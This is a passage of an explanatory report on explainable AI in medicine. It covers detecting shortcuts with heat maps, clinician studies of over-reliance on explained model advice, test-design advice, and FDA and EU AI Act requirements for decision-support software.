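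To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the target class. A normal model was one that moved fewer than 10% for every combination of shortcut and class.

They then compared heat maps with a similarity index that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. These are the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag:

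| Maps compared | What the comparison tests | Input gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | Detection of a known shortcut (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps of an untagged image | Warning about an unknown shortcut (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | False alarms (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.61 |

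SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored close to the input gradient. All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, even for normal models that did not use it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to edit the image and rerun the model, but it does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

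Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown shortcut, but their similarity scores support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.37 means weak similarity, so the maps from faulty and normal models did differ, although maps from two normal models might differ just as much. In practice, a developer with one suspect model has no normal version to compare it with.

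*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing explanation methods on this task and, more encouragingly, reports that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The two papers could both be right, because explanations could contain a statistical trace of a shortcut that a person looking at them would miss.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One randomly chosen group learned beforehand about possible shortcuts. Besides heat maps, the study tested a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output. The median ratings for faulty models were:

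| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made participants more doubtful, but a typical participant rejected the faulty model only when given both a warning and TCAV. TCAV users have to name a concept before testing it, so the method can only confirm problems they already suspect. The participants judged photographs of dogs, so their ratings do not show what clinicians would notice on an X-ray.

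An audit of a model trained on clinical notes has the same limitation. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on notes from 1,956 spine operations to predict whether the patient would go home the next day. They computed SHAP values for the words, masked those that had high values and were on a predefined list, such as "discharge", "dc" and "tomorrow", and retrained the model. The retrained model was better calibrated and made fewer overconfident predictions of discharge, but it found fewer of the patients who did go home the next day.

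Because the audit relied on the list, it could detect only words that Cho and colleagues already suspected. It also could not distinguish leaked information from sound clinical judgement. A surgeon who writes "likely home tomorrow" may be recording a decision already made or correctly judging the patient's recovery.

### Heat maps as error detectors at three sites

Hospitals may also hope that a heat map will expose individual errors, since a map that highlights the wrong place seems to suggest a wrong prediction. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea in November 2026 with the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. They trained both on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at three sites:

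| Site | X-rays | Source of the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, the training hospital | 21,834 | Text of the radiology reports |
| Stanford Hospital | 720 | Consensus of three or five radiologists |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 3,000 | Consensus of five radiologists |

Each model decided whether each of up to 12 findings was present, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions, or flags, were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors that a heat map could reveal.

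For a new patient, no radiologist has marked the disease, so software cannot check whether the map highlights it. Chapagai and colleagues instead measured how strongly the map concentrates on the chest. They call this anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest region / share of the image that this region covers

If the chest region covers 55% of the image and contains 88% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.6. A uniform map has an enrichment of 1. On the benchmark described earlier, Grad-CAM's peaks missed the marked disease far more often than other radiologists did.

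The comparison signal was the model's confidence, which Chapagai and colleagues measured mainly by the margin, the distance in log-odds between the predicted probability and the threshold for a flag. They compared the signals using a version of the AUROC that gives the probability that a random correct flag scores higher than a random wrong one.

| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
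| Enrichment, DenseNet-121 | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Enrichment, transformer | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Margin, DenseNet-121 | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The transformer's margin scored 0.660 at NIH and about the same at the other two sites. Enrichment was close to chance in every case except DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where the margin still did better.

A weak signal can still be useful if it adds information to a stronger one. To test this for enrichment, Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector from two measures of confidence, the margin and how much the output changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment added and once without. Enrichment never raised the detector's AUROC for flags by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 at any site. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, it lowered the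 AUROC by 0.023.

The loss in Hanoi occurred because the relationship between map concentration and error reversed. At NIH, DenseNet-121's flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the same confidence, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be errors. In Hanoi, such flags were more often right. Enrichment scores based on LIME and SHAP moved in the same direction between the two sites, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM.

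Much of the reversal probably reflects a different mix of findings. For example, maps for an enlarged heart might always have an enrichment of 1.8, and maps for pleural thickening 1.4. If 30% of the heart flags and 50% of the thickening flags are right in one hospital, high enrichment there suggests an error. If the figures are 70% and 40% in another hospital, high enrichment suggests a correct flag. In both hospitals, enrichment would be no help in telling right from wrong flags for the same finding. The real data roughly fit this pattern: within single findings, the median AUROC of DenseNet-121's enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Errors in the NIH labels may also have contributed, because some flags that counted as wrong were probably right.

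Confidence did better than enrichment because the margin measures the amount of evidence behind a flag, and flags just above the threshold are wrong more often than flags far above it. Enrichment measures only where the evidence is, and for DenseNet-121 its median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all sites for both correct and wrong flags. The chest is also a large region, and a more precise measure of location might be more informative.

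Even the margin helped only modestly in identifying false flags. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false. Keeping only the half of the flags with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%.

Explanations were more informative about missed findings. When DenseNet-121 failed to flag a disease that was present, its map was usually more concentrated on the chest than when the disease was absent. This suggests that real evidence of disease left the score just below the threshold, which the margin mostly captures too. Enrichment added almost nothing to the detector fitted at NIH, but refitting the detector with local labels produced gains of 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi.

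Chapagai and colleagues think hospitals should use such local labels to adjust thresholds and confidence scores instead. With the NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 flagged only one of the 121 Stanford X-rays with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), although its AUROC for this finding was 0.83. With a lower threshold, the model would have flagged many more of them. Showing a heat map beside each flag could not have helped the patients it missed.

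### An audit procedure

A developer can organise the search for shortcuts in five steps.

1. List the suspected shortcuts before looking at any explanation. Compare patients with and without the outcome by hospital, machine, camera angle, text markers and date, and ask the staff who collected the data why they differ. Software can help with images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free program that checks large collections and suggests which images people should review. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each test for one image property. They found that sharpness and contrast separated the classes in COVIDx, a public Covid-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.
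2. Pool the explanations over many cases. According to the Allen School, Janizek warned that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays. By the earlier calculation for rare responses, a random sample needs about 150 images to have a 95% chance of including a shortcut that affects 2% of them. Grote suggests clustering the heat maps. The sample should also include images with each suspected cue, and the maps should explain the class that the cue would favour, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend.
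3. Alter the suspected input and rerun the model. Add the cue to some cases, remove it from others, and make random changes of the same size as a control. Record how many decisions change as well as the average shift in the output. For tabular data, change one code or measurement, or a linked group of them.
4. Retest on outside data. Report results separately for patients with and without each suspected cue, because a shortcut that also works in the new hospital can raise the overall AUROC there. Check calibration and thresholds at the same time.
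5. Monitor the model after release. Regularly compare a sample of its decisions with correct labels, and track its confidence and the mix of findings. A change in the explanations can be a reason to investigate, but it does not show that decisions have become worse. At Stanford, DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings compared, while the transformer's maps became more concentrated overall.

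Suppose a team auditing a pneumonia classifier suspects that the model relies on the word "PORTABLE", which appears on X-rays taken at the bedside of patients too ill to stand. Heat maps of 300 X-rays often highlight the word. When the team pastes it onto 1,000 X-rays that the model had not flagged, the model flags 180 of them, compared with 6 after pasting a random patch of the same size. At an outside hospital, the AUROC is 0.88 for all patients but only about 0.72 both among bedside X-rays and among the rest. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from recognising which patients were too ill to stand.

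The team should then remove the word from the training images, retrain the model and repeat the last three steps. The classifier may still recognise bedside X-rays from the patient's position, so its separate results for bedside and other X-rays matter more than whether the heat maps look better.

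## Showing explanations to clinicians

A clinician usually has one patient to decide about, little time, and no way to check a doubtful explanation by editing the input and rerunning the model, as a developer can. The explanation therefore has to help with the decision without further testing. Researchers have studied whether explanations do help, and the results depend heavily on what they measured. Clinicians tend to like explanations, and some explanations lead them to follow a model more closely, but there is much less evidence that explanations help them notice when the model is wrong.

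### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

| Outcome | Typical measure | Why a good result may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of satisfaction, trust or usefulness | People can like an explanation that makes them less accurate |
| Understanding | Questions about what a plot means | Someone can read a plot correctly without knowing whether the prediction is right |
| Acceptance | Agreement with the model, or movement towards its estimate | Clinicians may also follow wrong advice |
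| Accuracy | Share of correct diagnoses, or average error | A good average can hide harm in the cases where the model is wrong |

According to the review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, researchers measured clinicians' performance much more often than their attitudes or decisions, and only five studies measured all three. If accuracy did not improve in one of the other studies, it is hard to tell whether clinicians ignored good advice or followed bad advice.

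Researchers who build models often don't ask clinicians to evaluate the explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 cardiac studies. Almost half of the studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

### Liking and understanding

Some of the most favourable results for SHAP come from a study of a sepsis test authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, the test's screen for real patients, with and without SHAP values. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they reported that they better understood how the algorithm had reached its result,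 and all 30 preferred the screen with SHAP.

Clinicians can therefore learn to read SHAP values. The published interval for correct readings, 95% to 99%, is probably too narrow, because each clinician made eight of the assessments. More importantly, the study mainly measured interpretation and self-reported understanding, so it does not show whether anyone diagnosed sepsis more accurately.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions and counterfactuals with rules, which list conditions that are enough to produce the prediction, for example a heart rate above 92 together with a raised lactate and two other findings. The researchers showed 39 nurses and physicians all three types of explanation for five synthetic patients. The model predicted the risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Participants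 rated, from −2 to +2, their agreement that each explanation had increased their trust and understanding. They also ranked the five most important predictors for each patient and could change the ranking after every explanation.

| Average result | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that trust in the predictions increased | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Agreement that understanding of the model increased | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
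| Number of predictors re-ranked | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions were rated highest on all three measures, and Brown and colleagues recommend them as the main form of explanation. But the ratings differed by only about 0.2 points, and the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant in a final questionnaire. The patients were also all at high risk, so no participant faced a false alarm, and it is unknown whether the extra trust was deserved.

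In interviews, Haas and colleagues showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of a patient's predicted risk that heart failure would soon worsen: SHAP, rules and counterfactuals. Most preferred SHAP for its simple graph and found the rules too superficial. They valued the counterfactuals for suggesting actions, though such actions are only sure to change the model's output and may not lower the patient's risk.

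Explanations do not always increase clinicians' trust. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding them to a model's output made no significant difference to satisfaction, trust or understanding. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature on trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises the review's findings as mixed: trust can rise when explanations are clear, brief and clinically relevant, and stay the same or fall when they are confusing or do not suit the task.

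According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, an explanation should give clinicians enough trust to be comfortable with a model, but not so much that they defer to it when it is wrong. Researchers cannot tell from trust ratings whether an explanation achieves this, so they also have to observe clinicians' decisions.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure acceptance by asking for an estimate before and after the clinician sees the model's:

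weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy has lasted 200 days. The model's estimate is 220 days, and the sonographer then changes their own to 213. The weight of advice is (200 − 213) / (200 − 220) = 0.65, so the sonographer moved 65% of the way towards the model's estimate. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means full adoption. The value is negative if the clinician moves away from the model's estimate, and above 1 if the clinician moves past it.

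The formula becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the model's. If the model's estimate were 201 days, revising an estimate from 200 to 203 days would give a weight of 3. Researchers therefore usually exclude such cases.

The true answer does not appear in the formula. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, bring it in by checking whether the model was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate. Moving towards a more accurate model, or not moving towards a less accurate one, is appropriate reliance. Moving towards a less accurate model is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a more accurate one is under-reliance. In the example, the same change of 13 days can be either good or bad:

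| True length | Error before advice | Model's error | Error after advice | Type of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 days | 22 days | 2 days | 9 days | Appropriate |
| 195 days | 5 days | 25 days | 18 days | Over-reliance |

This classification is also flawed, because it can count an improved estimate as over-reliance when the sonographer and the model err in opposite directions. If the true length were 209 days, the sonographer's first estimate would be off by 9 days and the model's by 11. Moving to 213 days would cut the sonographer's error to 4 days but still count as over-reliance. Studies therefore need to measure accuracy separately.

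*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three ways of presenting a model's result to 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. For each, participants made decisions about six vignettes (short descriptions of patients) before and after seeing the model's result. Acceptance was highest when the clinical interpretation was included. Among faculty members, the average weight of advice, a measure of acceptance, was 0.34 for the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the interpretation added. For residents, who are still in training, the values were 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73.

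The study also compared trust, satisfaction and usability, which were all correlated with acceptance. None of these outcomes shows whether the final decisions were better. The faculty members' move from 0.34 to 0.73 probably helped if the model was more accurate than the clinicians, but if it was less accurate, the most persuasive explanation probably did the most harm.

### Following advice that may be wrong

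In an experiment in Pavia, clinicians often agreed with a model's incorrect predictions. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten clinicians a model's predictions of whether patients who had come to an emergency department with Covid-19 needed to stay in hospital. Each clinician saw five correct and five incorrect predictions, all with explanations. The clinicians preferred SHAP to the other explanation methods. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions, although only half were correct.

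Clinicians with perfect judgement would have agreed with 50% of the predictions. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 36 of the 50 incorrect ones, or 72%. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and those decisions may sometimes have been wrong. The clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, so they had time to build trust before the errors began. Because nobody saw the predictions without explanations, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations caused the high agreement.

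How much this matters depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of correct advice, the average effect of the advice is

change in accuracy = p × gain when the advice is right − (1 − p) × loss when it is wrong

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the numbers for this calculation, though its 623 participants had no medical training. Each participant judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The model classified ten of them correctly. Every participant saw the model's prediction and confidence level, and some groups also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. The last column of the table applies the measured effects to a model that is right only half the time.

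| Shown to participants | Change when the model was right | Change when it was wrong | Average with 10 of 12 right | Average if half were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points | −3.0 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | −3.1 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | −3.9 |

The written explanation gave the best average result in the experiment because it made people follow a model that was usually right. It did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. If the model had been right only half the time and people had followed it just as closely, the same explanation would have given the worst average. A hospital that sees only the average from a test of an accurate model could easily conclude that the explanation improved people's judgement.

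### What happens to clinicians' accuracy

The largest of these experiments was a randomised trial that ran from April 2022 to January 2023. Researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The trial used nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

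The clinicians' baseline accuracy, measured on two vignettes without a model, was 73.0%. Six other vignettes included a model's prediction, three from a standard model and three from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which exposed the bias when there was one. The table gives the change from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

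| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Prediction with explanation | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not. The interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2 points, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Even a benefit at the top of that interval would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without any model. With the standard model, clinicians who saw explanations were 1.5 points more accurate, but this difference may also be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap widely.

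Most of the harm from the biased model remained in this trial, which casts doubt on the hope that clinicians will reject a prediction when its explanation looks odd. The clinicians had one picture per patient and no way to test a suspicion.

A second randomised experiment, in 2022, compared two forms of explanation for chest X-rays. In it, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each judged eight cases with advice that was right in six and wrong in two. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area (a local explanation) or a typical X-ray of the proposed disease for comparison (which the researchers classed as global).

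| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, the boxes led physicians to make more correct diagnoses and spend less time considering it. When the advice was wrong, there was no significant difference, and about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong in both groups. Physicians shown the boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers call simple trust. But they did not rate the advice as significantly more useful, so the effect would not have shown up in questionnaires.

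Everyone who received the advice also received an explanation, so the experiment can compare the two forms of explanation but cannot show that either is better than none. The results also may not apply to real heat maps, because radiologists wrote the advice and drew the boxes, which are likely to be much tidier than a heat map.

Written explanations carry a similar risk. In another experiment, 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays, some with heat maps, some with written explanations and some with neither. The written explanations led to over-reliance.

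### Evidence for resilience and for benefit

Xu and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about doctors in a second experiment, in which 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in photographs of skin conditions, using the same four displays. Without help, the physicians' first answer was right in 11.5% of cases, and predictions raised this by more than 20 percentage points. Xu and colleagues found that wrong predictions had almost no effect on accuracy with any of the displays, which they attribute to the physicians' medical expertise.

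Another explanation is that the physicians started with low accuracy. They were right in only about one case in nine, so there were few correct answers that bad advice could make wrong. In the respiratory failure trial, clinicians started at 73% accuracy, and bad advice lowered it by 11 percentage points.

The same problem affects the measure of deference. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they gave no correct answers in the cases where the model was wrong. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing two such cases and being counted as deferential. Some of the link they report between deference and low initial accuracy therefore follows from the definition.

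The benefit of leaving out the explanation is uncertain too. Zewe writes in the MIT News report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with a prediction alone. The average improvement was 8.1 points smaller with written explanations than with a prediction alone, but the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. With written explanations, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without any help from the model.

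Other experiments have found that explanations improve accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested different formats for a language model's explanations in radiology vignettes. Accuracy was 7.2% higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the standard output without an explanation, and 9.7% higher than with a list of possible diagnoses. The results may differ from those of the skin experiment because Xu and colleagues had one model make the prediction and a language model justify it afterwards, so a wrong prediction came with arguments in its favour. Reasoning that leads to a diagnosis may give a physician more chances to find the mistaken step.

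Haas and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps were more accurate than those who used the model without them, but overruled the model's errors less often. Like the written explanations in the melanoma experiment, the heat maps may have improved accuracy partly by making people follow a good model more closely.

### Large differences between clinicians

Opposite effects in different people can also cancel out in an average. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the length of pregnancy from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads, without taking measurements. In the first stage they saw only the image. In the second, at least a day later, they also saw the model's estimate. In the third, they also saw an explanation made up of heat maps and parts of training images that the model had identified as similar.

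The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

With the explanation, six participants improved by up to 7.1 days and four got worse by up to 4.6 days. A 95% interval for the average change, calculated from the ten individual changes, runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Participants always saw the explanation last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

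The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was significant. Participants became significantly more confident, although their accuracy did not clearly improve. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who these participants would be. The participant whose error grew most said it was interesting to see how the model had reached its estimates, while another found the explanations "very confusing".

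Sonographers normally measure the head, so none of the participants had been trained to judge age by eye, and the size of the effects may differ in familiar tasks. Still, the variation suggests that hospitals would be taking a risk if they gave everyone the same display after consulting only a few enthusiastic colleagues.

### Layout and timing

Clinicians largely agree on the layout they want. According to the review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, they prefer simple charts, with related predictors grouped and the largest contributions first. They also want the patient's results on the same screen and risks shown as whole-number percentages. They find decimals and negative values confusing. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of 39 participants wanted to see only the few most important predictors.

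A standard SHAP plot in log-odds does not meet several of these wishes. A display for clinicians could give attributions in percentage points, such as "lowers the predicted risk by 4 points" instead of "−0.04". Creatinine and the filtration rate could share one bar, and a final bar could combine all the smaller contributions so that the total still matches the prediction. Labelling each test result with its name and date would help clinicians spot outdated data.

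These choices make a plot easier to read, but the experiment with boxes on X-rays suggests that clinicians may also agree faster with advice that is easy to take in. Researchers should test clearer layouts with wrong advice, just as they should test new explanation methods.

Another choice is whether clinicians see the model's diagnosis before or after making their own. Xu and colleagues had half of their participants make a diagnosis first and half see the model's first. The order made no significant difference to the physicians' final accuracy, but more of them counted as deferential when they saw the model's diagnosis first. The increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. This is a sensible precaution where a wrong prediction could do serious harm, but the evidence for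 it is weak because it relies on the flawed measure of deference. Making a diagnosis first also takes time, and it is impractical for alerts meant to draw attention to patients whom nobody was worried about.

### From vignettes to patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes or stored images. With these, researchers can give every participant the same cases and choose which predictions are wrong; deliberately showing wrong predictions would be unethical with real patients. But the participants know no patient will suffer from a mistake. They cannot examine the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague, and they use the model for an hour or so instead of months. Over months of practice, clinicians might learn to recognise a model's typical errors, or they might stop reading the explanations.

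Even a real improvement in accuracy may have little effect on patients' health. If explanations raise diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, the difference seen with the standard model in the respiratory trial, 15 more patients per 1,000 are diagnosed correctly. If the correct diagnosis leads to better treatment for five of those 15, and better treatment saves one in ten patients who get it, the explanations prevent 0.5 deaths per 1,000 patients.

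At a death rate of 10%, a trial would need almost six million patients in each group to detect such a difference reliably. Trials are therefore unlikely ever to provide direct proof that explanations affect deaths. Hospitals can more realistically measure earlier steps, such as the time to the right treatment, the number of unnecessary tests and how often clinicians correctly overrule the model.

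### Designing a user test

A hospital or developer can run a useful test before release if it plans for the model's errors from the start.

1. **Choose cases with a reliable answer, and include wrong advice.** The errors should be real ones from the model's test data, with the explanations that the software produced for them. An invented error with a neat explanation could be easier or harder to spot. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, there are enough errors to study without making participants suspect every prediction. The order should be random.
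2. **Compare three displays.** Some cases should have no model, some the prediction alone and some the prediction with the explanation. Without the second group, nobody can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Each clinician can use all three, but with different cases, and the order of the displays should vary between clinicians.
3. **Follow the planned workflow.** If clinicians will see the model's output at once, the main test should show it at once. Asking for a first estimate makes it possible to calculate the weight of advice, but it may also make people more independent than they would be on the ward.
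4. **Measure accuracy and time.** Report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, then combine the two figures using the model's real error rate and the formula given earlier. Record the time per case, since a small gain may not justify an extra minute for every patient. Acceptance, confidence and satisfaction can help to explain the results but should not decide them.
5. **Check comprehension with questions that catch likely mistakes.** In the earlier kidney example, a drug had an attribution of 15 percentage points. A good question is whether stopping the drug would lower the patient's risk of kidney injury by 15 points. The right answer is that the plot does not show this. Someone who can only point to the longest bar has not understood enough to use the plot safely.

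The wrong-advice cases determine how many clinicians the test needs. If accuracy in these cases is near 50%, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two displays takes about 400 answers for each display. If each clinician answers five wrong-advice cases with each display, the test needs 80 clinicians, plus somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike. The experiment with 220 physicians had only about 220 such answers for each type of explanation, enough to detect a difference of roughly 12 points.

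A single hospital may not be able to recruit that many people and may have to run the test jointly with other hospitals or the vendor. It should also decide in advance how much less accurate it would let clinicians become when the model's advice is wrong, for example 3 points less than when they see the prediction alone. If the confidence interval includes a larger loss, the test has not shown that the explanation is safe to add.

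## Meeting legal and reporting requirements

A SHAP plot or a heat map rarely satisfies a legal requirement on its own. American guidance and the European Union's AI Act both call for information that helps professionals judge a model's output, but neither prescribes a method of explanation. Much of that information concerns the model's purpose, data and accuracy, which SHAP plots and heat maps cannot show.

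### When American decision-support software is not a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA interprets this exclusion in guidance that it revised twice in January 2026. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the previous version, from 2022, imposed conditions not in the statute. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January. It is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law.

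Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the statute:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from a monitoring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and leaves the decision to the professional's judgement.
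4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, a chest X-ray classifier is a device because it analyses a medical image, whether or not it displays a heat map. The boundary is less clear for models built on health records. The FDA counts a single potassium result as medical information, but treats a series of troponin readings over 24 hours as a pattern. Yet software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel can be exempt. A kidney model that uses a series of creatinine results could be either exempt or a device.

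Urgency also rules out the exemption, because a professional who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. In one of the guidance's examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, even though it gives one result instead of several options. If the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the agency would regulate it as a device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device for the same reason. An alert for kidney injury within 48 hours would probably be one too, and adding a SHAP plot would not change that.

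### What independent review requires

For software that has non-urgent uses and does not use images, an explanation might matter for meeting the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends providing four kinds of information, but developers may use another approach that achieves the same purpose.

| Recommended information | What a SHAP plot contributes |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended user and patient population | Nothing |
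| Required inputs, how to obtain them, and data quality requirements | The names of the inputs shown in the plot |
| How the developers built and validated the algorithm, with the data and results | Nothing |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | The most influential predictors, but missing values only if the display marks them |

The guidance gives an example of software that does not meet the fourth criterion. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the written mammography report, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails because the professional cannot tell which information it uses, has too little detail about the training and validation data to judge whether the results would generalise, and cannot see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A SHAP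 plot could help with the last problem and, in part, with the first, but the developers would still have to disclose all the inputs and describe the data.

Even the key variables are only part of the basis for a recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, the professional can read the clinical guidelines behind a list of treatments and see how the patient meets their criteria. When a plot attributes 12 percentage points of risk to creatinine, the professional has no such source to check the figure against. A SHAP plot is therefore useful evidence for the fourth criterion, but a weak case for exemption if the developers offer little else.

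Software that fails the criteria can still be marketed, but its developer has to meet the requirements for devices. The sepsis test that clinicians preferred with SHAP values, described in the previous section, is an authorised device.

The FDA has also agreed principles on transparency with Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* distinguishes three terms:

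- **Transparency** is the degree to which a developer clearly communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development and performance.
- **Logic** is information about how the device reached an output.
- **Explainability** is the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic.

A device can be transparent in this sense without being fully explainable. The regulators' voluntary principles recommend describing the device's logic when it is "available and easily understood", along with known biases, confidence intervals and patient groups that the data represent poorly. More detailed advice may follow. The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, and MedTech Dive reports that it plans to issue a final version.

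### Information for hospitals under the EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. A medical system can be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale under product law (Annex I of the Act). This includes most software sold in the EU for diagnosis or treatment decisions. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), a few of which concern health care.

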